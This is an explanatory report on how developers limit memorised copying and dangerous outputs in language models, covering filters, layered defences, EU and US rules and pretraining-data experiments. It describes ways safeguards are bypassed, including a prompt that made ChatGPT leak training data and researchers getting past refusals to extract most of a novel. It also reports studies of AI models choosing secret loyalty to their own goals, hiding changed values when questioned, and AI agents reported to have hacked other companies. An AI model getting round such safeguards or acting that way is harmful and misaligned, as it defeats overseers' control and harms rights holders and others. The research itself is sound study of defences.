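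The software sets λ afresh for each token to keep the blend from straying too far from the safe model over the whole answer. When the two models' predictions are similar, it hardly has to intervene and can save the unused allowance for later tokens. A large difference suggests that the ordinary model may be reciting memorized text. In tests on 16 copyrighted novels with six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary model and the safe one. The safe model can be much smaller than the ordinary one, so the overhead is modest.

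### Twenty thousand alarms for 24 copies

Filters have to find rare events in an enormous number of ordinary conversations, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In its September 2026 brief against a group of news publishers, which has the same title as its brief against the authors, OpenAI (2026) reported that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles. He found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012%. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company repeated the figure in another brief that October.

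Suppose OpenAI added a filter that caught all 24 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations, a rate Anthropic's researchers often used when setting up their classifiers. The filter would raise about 20,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 834 would be genuine.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 20 million conversations | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 1 in 834 |
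| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1 in 84 |
| 0.001% | 200 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.0001% | 20 | More than half |

The conversations contained 95 million answers. If the filter checked each one separately with the same 0.1% error rate, it would raise about 95,000 false alarms.

Whether 20,000 false alarms are acceptable to catch 24 real cases depends on what the filter does next and what it prevents. Refusing 20,000 harmless requests would be too much if it only stopped 24 short quotations, and the longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. Rewriting a sentence in 20,000 answers would bother hardly anyone. If one of the 24 were usable instructions for a weapon, a company might willingly accept 20,000 refusals. Matching long passages can also keep false alarms well below 0.1%, because long matches rarely happen by chance, though many of the matches it finds will be lawful quotations.

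The figure of 24 comes from a defendant and leaves out close paraphrases. It describes ordinary customers using ChatGPT with its protections on, so it measures what got past the safeguards, not what the models had memorised. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts reported similarly low rates, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. But in an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations might support their claim, which would be 200 to 1,200 of them. The publishers also dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of obstructing the sampling and of deleting or compressing billions of conversations.

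People who try to extract text get more of it. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their content on average. In the authors' case, the plaintiffs' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts and obtained a continuous 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book, but the passage is far longer than anything OpenAI's expert found in the sampled conversations.

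### What filters miss

A filter that looks for exact matches will miss a copy with a few changed words. Ippolito and colleagues found that when a filter blocks the original text, models often misspell a word or alter the punctuation without being prompted to. In their worst case, an exact filter would have missed as many copies as it caught. They also got memorised code past Copilot's filter with fairly ordinary requests. A looser match would catch more of these copies but would also flag more lawful writing, and no measure of similarity settles whether a copy infringes. Matching words also cannot detect non-literal copying.

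An index also protects only the works in it. A company can easily add a bestseller, but it may not know that a self-published novel exists, let alone who owns it. OpenAI's index is narrower still, because it holds only the passages that the company's own tests identified as likely to be copied. Anthropic's classifiers are similarly limited to the weapons named in the constitution, and covering a new danger requires new rules, new training examples and more testing.

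Filters can also fail because of ordinary bugs in the software around them. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it as harmful.

The most serious limit is that someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out all of these protections. A company that hosts its own model keeps control over them. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) suggests that this control may count towards the company's liability for its users' infringement.

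## The case for acting at several stages, and the rules that ask for it

A developer who filters the training data can't stop a user from pasting the information that was removed into a prompt. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and an output filter protects only copies of the model that run behind it. Engineers who favour "defence in depth" argue that a developer should use all of these protections, because one may stop what another misses.

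### When extra layers help

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same cases, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Real layers probably fall in between. Suppose that 2% of cases get past every layer, perhaps because they are disguised in a way no engineer anticipated, and that the layers' other misses are independent.

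| Layers | All misses independent | 2% of cases defeat every layer | All layers miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% | 10% |

If the layers share a weakness, the third helps a little and the fourth hardly at all. The developer would do better to find out what those 2% have in common.

The calculation also assumes that cases arrive at random, but an attacker keeps changing a request until something works. A persistent attacker therefore has a good chance of success even when the failure rate is only 0.1%.

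In practice, some layers of protection stop attacks that others miss. In Anthropic's tests of its weapons classifiers, the prompt classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that refusal training had missed, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. But both classifiers learned from examples based on the same written list of rules, so a danger missing from the list could get past both.

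Protections against copying seem more likely to fail together, because deduplication, the goldfish loss and an index of protected passages all rely on matching exact or nearly exact text. A famous novel that circulates online in many slightly different versions could get past all three.

An attacker who combines methods can also defeat layers that cover different weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* demonstrates this by combining fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt. The filters around an open-weight model can all fail at once, however different they are, because a user can run the model without them.

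### Removal and suppression

Protections at different stages can also do different jobs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims that engineers often group together as unlearning. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training examples, most reliably by retraining the model without them. Other exact methods take less compute but work only if the developer planned for them before training. Suppression makes unwanted content less likely to appear, either by training the model further or by putting a filter around it. By this definition, most unlearning methods for generative models are suppression.

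Removing examples from the training data doesn't guarantee that similar content will stay out of a model's output. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included photographs people had taken of him. A developer could look for every such photograph, but would then have to decide whether to delete pictures of Halloween costumes, other cartoon mice and parodies too. Suppressing output hides data from users but leaves it in the model, so it probably won't satisfy a law that requires the developer to delete someone's data from the model.

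Bogen and colleagues therefore match the method to the complaint. A person who never agreed to the use of their data objects to the training itself, so removal fits, and it may be enough even if the model can still guess things about them from other people's data. Removal may also be necessary for illegal material such as images of child abuse. For copyright, they think suppression is often closer to what people want, since a copyright owner usually objects to a substantially similar output, which may draw on many works. But they set aside the question of whether the weights themselves are a copy. If they are, removal could matter more.

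European privacy law offers a precedent for suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled on requests to remove personal information from Google's search results. Google had to hide the links from users in Europe, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to assign to either deletion or suppression. A developer can delete the structure of the smallpox virus from the training data, but a model could work out the formulas of some toxic molecules from school chemistry, which nobody wants to delete. Suppression can block the resulting answer if a filter recognises it. Neither method controls what people do with harmless answers, and someone with most of a recipe might need only one ordinary fact about a reaction to complete it.

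Removal and filtering can also conflict. A filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so a company that removes him from its model may have to keep information about him elsewhere in its system. A company that deletes a novel from its training data but wants to block quotations from it still needs some record of the text, even if only a compact index.

Bogen and colleagues do not expect technical methods to improve much soon. They recommend that judges and regulators look for reasonable best efforts, which might mean removing specified data and suppressing related outputs, and not impose massive fines if a model still produces something similar. This is a modest case for several layers, because they would show that the developer took care but would not show that the model is safe.

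### What developers combine

One example of combining protections before release is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights that the company Reflection introduced in late 2026. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates from the training data to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

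Deduplication, which matched near-identical documents, cut the main part of Beam's web data from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. Reflection then repeated some of the remaining text because more training on good material improves a model. On average, Beam trained on each token 1.73 times, and on each token of code 2.32 times. A popular passage can be repeated far more often than that on the open web, so deduplication probably still helped, but the added repetition worked against it to some extent.

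Engineers did the safety training on a second model from the same base, then merged its behaviour into Beam. The second model's reinforcement learning used five harmful requests for every harmless one. This improved its refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but made it 10.5% less likely to answer harmless ones. Merging then weakened refusals by 4.4% and raised the rate of answering harmless requests by 9.9%. In Reflection's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

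Beam has fewer layers of protection against biological weapons than this list suggests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no data filter aimed at weapons knowledge and leaves detection of individual harms to future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, while expert biologists had a median score below 31%. Refusal training is therefore the main barrier to users getting that knowledge from Beam, and anyone who downloads the weights can train it away. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Reflection based that judgement on what other models can already do, much as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

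A company that hosts its own model can add filters to this combination, as OpenAI does to prevent copying and Anthropic does to prevent weapons advice. Those filters stay in place because users never receive the model's weights.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can show that they comply. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) led the group that drafted the code's copyright chapter, which they set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A separate safety chapter has ten commitments, including analysing severe risks and reporting on the measures taken against them (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025). This chapter covers only models that carry a "systemic risk" (Gilbert + Tobin, *EU's General Purpose AI Code*).

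| Stage | Copyright chapter | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Respect paywalls and machine-readable opt-outs; exclude websites that authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers | Gives filtering training data as an example |
| Further training | No separate measure | Gives training a model to refuse as an example |
| Prompts and outputs | Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing copies of training content; prohibit infringing uses | Gives monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as examples |
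| Complaints | Provide a contact and act on complaints within a reasonable time | Not a copyright procedure |

The copyright chapter is stricter about data collection than about later stages. A company that signs must use crawlers that follow robots.txt, but may choose its own safeguards against infringing output. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, an earlier draft also called for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising so much that it repeatedly produces infringing outputs. Communia (2025), a group that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version dropped the memorisation measure and kept only the one on outputs.

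A company that hosts its own model could therefore probably meet the output commitment with a good filter, even if the model has memorised many books. The commitment also applies when a company supplies its model to another business. The next user of an open-weight model may leave out the filter, so the developer would have to change the data or the weights to have much effect. The chapter doesn't specify how much would be enough. For open-source models, it replaces the contractual ban on infringing uses with a warning in the documentation.

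The final code also left out a proposed duty to check the source of copyrighted data bought from others. Lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* call this a blind spot that could let unlawful copies into training sets. Getting data from outside suppliers isn't unusual, and some of Beam's web data came from them. Copyright law still applies to such data, and under the code's own terms, following the code does not amount to compliance with that law.

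Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Act applies whether or not a company signs. It requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most advanced models must also address systemic risks.

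The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. But it prefers to start with technical discussions, the Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

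The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web, a Spanish technology site, reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 companies received them. Some requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and training summaries and went particularly to companies that had not taken part in the voluntary discussions or published a summary. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.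 These steps don't yet show which combination of safeguards the office will accept.

Since 2 December 2026, another part of the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Compliance depends on what the system generates, and the Act leaves the method open, so a company could try to comply by cleaning its data, training the model or filtering outputs.

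### What American rules and agreements require

US copyright law has no similar list of measures, but safeguards on outputs can affect whether training counts as fair use. One of the four fair use factors is how much of a work someone copied, and developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them. But in the Google Books case, the court also considered how much of each book the public could see. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that the factor may weigh less heavily against a developer whose model has effective limits on reproducing protected training material.

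On this view, a filter added at the last stage could help to justify copying at the first, because it would be evidence about whether the copying was fair to begin with. Utsunomiya and colleagues reject a different claim, that a filter can cure an infringement that has already happened. The filter would affect only one of the four fair use factors, and a court could still rule against the developer because of pirated sources or harm to the market. The U.S. Copyright Office's report is a pre-publication version that takes no position on specific cases and does not bind the courts.

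In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics and asked a federal court to order it to stop its Claude models from reproducing them. The two sides resolved that request with an agreement, which the judge approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and to apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It could change the guardrails as long as they did not become materially less effective. If the publishers reported that the guardrails were failing, Anthropic had to investigate and tell them whether and how it would respond.

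The agreement lets the publishers test outputs and complain without knowing what is in the weights. It doesn't require Anthropic to remove lyrics from its training data, and it left the dispute over training for the court to decide. It therefore supports filters as a practical remedy for complaints about outputs, but not as a replacement for action at other stages.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, lets developers choose the stage at which they apply safety measures. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply measures against them and review, before deployment, whether those measures are adequate. The computing used for fine-tuning counts towards the size threshold in the Act's definition of a frontier model. But the Act does not require data filtering, refusal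 training or output filters, and it does not cover copyright.

### Objections

The first drawback of layering is the expense. The extra computing can be cheap, as it was for the *Deep Ignorance* filter and Anthropic's latest classifiers, but a developer also has to pay for staff, labelled examples, repeated testing and the maintenance of every layer as the model changes.

Mistakes on harmless requests also accumulate across layers. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block about 3% (1 − 0.99³). If they all make the same mistakes, they block only 1%. The independence that makes layers effective against harmful requests therefore also increases wrongful refusals. A developer can reduce the problem by letting one layer trigger a second check instead of a refusal, as Anthropic does with its probe.

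Acting at several stages may be too much for small developers. Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank, criticised an earlier draft of the European code, noting that the Act's copyright duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. The final copyright chapter partly addresses this by making measures proportionate to the size of the company. A start-up can still follow robots.txt far more easily than it can build an index of protected books or test a model for memorisation.

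Companies that build on someone else's open model have to find or build their own filters, whereas services that provide access to a closed model usually include some. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, found that the available safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which raises the cost of using them. The experts still see safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. They recommend shared open tools, which would let small companies add layers of protection without building each one. But if many companies use the same filter, they will all have the same blind spots.

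The objection most relevant to regulators is that a long list of weak measures can look like strong protection. Beam's deduplication, data filtering and safety training are real protections, but they mostly address different problems. Removing duplicate web pages has no effect on whether a model will explain how to grow a virus, and a model trained to refuse requests about weapons can still recite a novel. OpenAI could have listed data filtering among the protections in gpt-oss, even though the filtering had little visible effect.

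A regulator can guard against this by asking about one harm at a time. For each harm, the developer would report which layers address it and how many cases get through with each layer switched off in turn and with all of them on. For an open-weight model, the most important figure is how many cases get through after someone has removed the filters and fine-tuned the weights.

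## Does a model need to see harmful material to be steered away from it?

Protections at different stages can conflict. Filtering abuse out of the training data may make a model worse at recognising abuse, and a model has to recognise abuse before it can learn to avoid it. Some researchers therefore want to leave toxic text in the data, so that the model learns a clear concept of toxicity for later training to act on. Others reply that later training only hides what a model learned early, and that the old behaviour returns when someone trains the model further.

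### A model trained partly on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment supporting exposure, described in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on Google's filtered C4 dataset and posts from 4chan, an online forum full of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the share of 4chan text in steps from 0% to 25%.

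Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the overlap runs from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). If toxicity overlaps with slang by 0.8, pushing the model one step away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 of a step away from slang. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a toy model with four dimensions, a concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it to the training data.

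The researchers then tried to make the Olmo models less toxic with steering, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a prompt asking for respectful answers. Steering finds the direction for toxicity in the model's internal numbers and shifts them away from it as the model writes. Software scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts.

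| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

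Before correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every kind of correction. The advantage was large for steering and preference training but small for supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and larger shares helped less.

Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it harmed the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison puts the two models at about the same level of damage, with medium steering for the 4chan model and strong steering for the other. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored 8.2 against 19.8 on Toxigen, but 14.3 against 13.3 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Exposure clearly helped when steering was light, but the evidence is mixed when it was heavy.

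Earlier research had found similar results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered data. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions. These models are very small by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it still matters to anyone building a comment moderation tool, which has to recognise abuse.

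### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that safety has to begin in pretraining, but they do much more than filter out harmful pages. They scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

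To test each addition, the researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and gave them ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems to see how well the models kept refusing harmful requests after harmless training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
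| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning labels added, with a search method that uses them | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. Before the mathematics training, all the models they compared had answered almost no harmful requests, so a developer who tested only at that point would have seen no difference between them.

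The experiment therefore gives some support for showing a model harmful material, provided the material comes with an explanation. But context accounts for only part of the improvement. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by about 10 points from the filtered model's level, and adding refusals and articles on ethics lowered it by nearly 14 more. The refusals and articles taught the model how to behave as well as what harmful text looks like.

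### Labelling harmful pages

A developer can also leave a harmful passage as it is and mark it. Maini and colleagues scattered a special warning token only through harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the token near harmful text. As the model writes an answer, the software keeps several possible continuations, calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If four continuations had probabilities of 1%, 3%, 20% and 60%, the software would drop the last two.

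Labels worked much better when they were introduced in pretraining. After the mathematics training, a model first given the labels during fine-tuning answered about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for one pretrained with them. But the search runs outside the model's weights, so the 8.4% in the table is more representative of a hosted service than of a downloaded model.

Labels can also mark behaviour that a developer expects the model to pick up by accident in later training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents explaining that AIs give harmful advice only in a special context, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token present and tested it without the token. A model with 120 billion weights gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model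 that had the same fine-tuning but was not trained on the explanatory documents.

The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion or 550 billion weights. Prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts also brought back some of the bad behaviour even when the token was absent. Telling the model in plain language during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked at least as well and needed no special pretraining.

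### When to start, and what comes last

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models first saw the same rewritten pages, refusals and labels. The models trained on 600 billion tokens. One received these additions from the start, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. Until then, the models saw only pages judged safe. A fourth model saw only pages judged safe throughout training.

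With ordinary text generation, the base models whose safety measures started 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the one that saw only safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With the search that uses warning labels, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the labels meant.

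The models that started seeing the added material earlier also saw more of it, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more of it did not consistently make a model safer. That means more is not always better, but a moderate amount, like the 10% that worked best in the 4chan experiment, could still be best regardless of when it is added.

The end of pretraining may matter most. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter model. One version ended with ordinary web text, and the other with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained both to give answers people prefer, and the refusal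 rate fell by 32.2 points in the first version and 24.0 in the second.

When the researchers put a block of web text after the safety text, most of the benefit disappeared. This is consistent with the timing study, in which the additions always continued to the end of pretraining.

The second version also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged the harm in the answers found at most a weak difference between the versions. The benefit depended on the proportion of safety text. It was 9.1 points when the safety text equalled about 1% of the earlier training, but only about 0.5 points when the same amount followed 4 trillion tokens. A developer would need about 40 billion tokens of such text to restore the 1% proportion.

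### Stories about AIs

Web text includes many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to act as an AI assistant may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. This bias in the text resembles the kind of general slant that even Ohm would correct in pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. They asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers also trained some models on invented documents about AIs facing similar choices, equal to about 1% of the training data. They wrote these documents to match the first group of questions in the table and did not use the second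 group when writing them.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, although it had backfired in *Safety Pretraining*. Adding good examples helped far more. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, so they also show the model harmful conduct in context. After identical fine-tuning, the model given stories of badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Supporters of exposing models to harmful material would expect this result, although Tice and colleagues are not sure of the cause.

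Results with larger models have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same stories, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. Its choices in similar scenarios still differed in the expected direction. But on more realistic conversations, good and bad stories mostly had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well behaved as one that had read neither. On agentic tasks, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may simply make the subject more prominent to the model, so that later training can work on it.

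Later training can also override what a model learned from such documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But they also showed that it takes little to reverse this effect.

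The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour saving money over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

### Whether the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The 4chan experiment measured offensive language, *Safety Pretraining* measured whether models answered harmful requests, and Tice and colleagues measured choices in imaginary situations. None tested whether a model needs dangerous technical knowledge to refuse to share it.

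Rathi and Radford tested something close to this by training their medicine-filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with individual medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

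Their explanation is that a model can learn to refuse unfamiliar vocabulary, and a subject like medicine has plenty of it. A model can therefore learn to decline questions about growing a virus without knowing how to grow one. Insults mostly use common words, so a model needs to have seen how people use those words to hurt someone. The method is crude, though, because the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse the other.

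Another difference is that Li and colleagues measured toxicity straight after correcting it, while Maini and colleagues first put their models through further, harmless training. Nobody has shown that the 4chan model's advantage would survive such training. Li and colleagues accept their opponents' main premise, that later training bypasses toxic behaviour without erasing it. They conclude that a developer might as well train the model to form a clear internal representation of toxicity that is easy to suppress.

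That is a reasonable risk for a company that hosts its own model and controls the steering. It is less reasonable for an open-weight model, because anyone can run the base model without the steering, and the base model trained on 4chan was the more toxic of the two. Rewritten pages and refusals are safer for open-weight models, since their effect is in the weights and has survived at least some harmless fine-tuning. But the evidence for them comes from models with 1.7 billion weights, and the tests of AI stories show that an effect found in small models can fade in larger ones with more later training.

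## Does later training remove memorised text or only hide it?

Both sides of the dispute over toxic data assume that later training hides what a model has learned without erasing it. Copyrighted books allow a more direct test of that assumption, because a model that reproduces several hundred words of a novel must have stored them. If chat training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) erased the text, only training on the same text again could bring it back.

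Chat training makes copying rarer. The assistant model Tulu 3, for instance, reproduced far fewer book passages than its base model. Such drops occur partly because a base model continues the text it receives, while a chatbot replies to it. A chatbot can therefore fail to reproduce a passage in the usual extraction test even when the whole passage is still in its weights.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT still held memorised text after its later training. They found a kind of prompt that made it abandon its conversational style, and a small share of the resulting output copied its pretraining data word for word. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the attack, reports that it made ChatGPT produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use. A prompt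 doesn't change the weights, so they must already have contained the text. The thesis also reports that some of the same researchers later fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### What base models have stored

The amount of memorised text varies widely from book to book. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose models that continue a text because the usual extraction test doesn't suit chatbots.

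The researchers ran that test on the first 100 tokens of a book, calculating the probability that the model would reproduce the second half of that passage exactly. They repeated this every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Part of a book counted as extractable if it fell in the second half of any passage whose probability reached a chosen threshold.

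| Model | Book | Extractable at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Over two-fifths of *Harry Potter* lay in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least half the time. Given only the book's first few words, the model could also generate nearly all the rest in one run. This required control over how the software chose each token, which users of a commercial service don't have. The model had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, whose author, Richard Kadrey, was a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta over Llama.

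Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% of their text extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at the usual threshold of 0.1%. For many others, the figure was above 10%. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average across a dataset is therefore of little use to an author who wants to know about one book.

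The researchers also ran the test on four books from 2025, published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one of these books, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely passage had odds of about one in ten quadrillion. This makes it very hard to explain the *Harry Potter* result as good guessing.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

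Commercial chatbots have had chat training and usually have filters too. *Extracting books from production language models* describes tests of four such models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model only a short piece of text from the start of a book and asked it to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away.

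The researchers counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, well over twice the usual minimum, to rule out coincidence. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs exclude the initial attempts to get past refusals.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest stretch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
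| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
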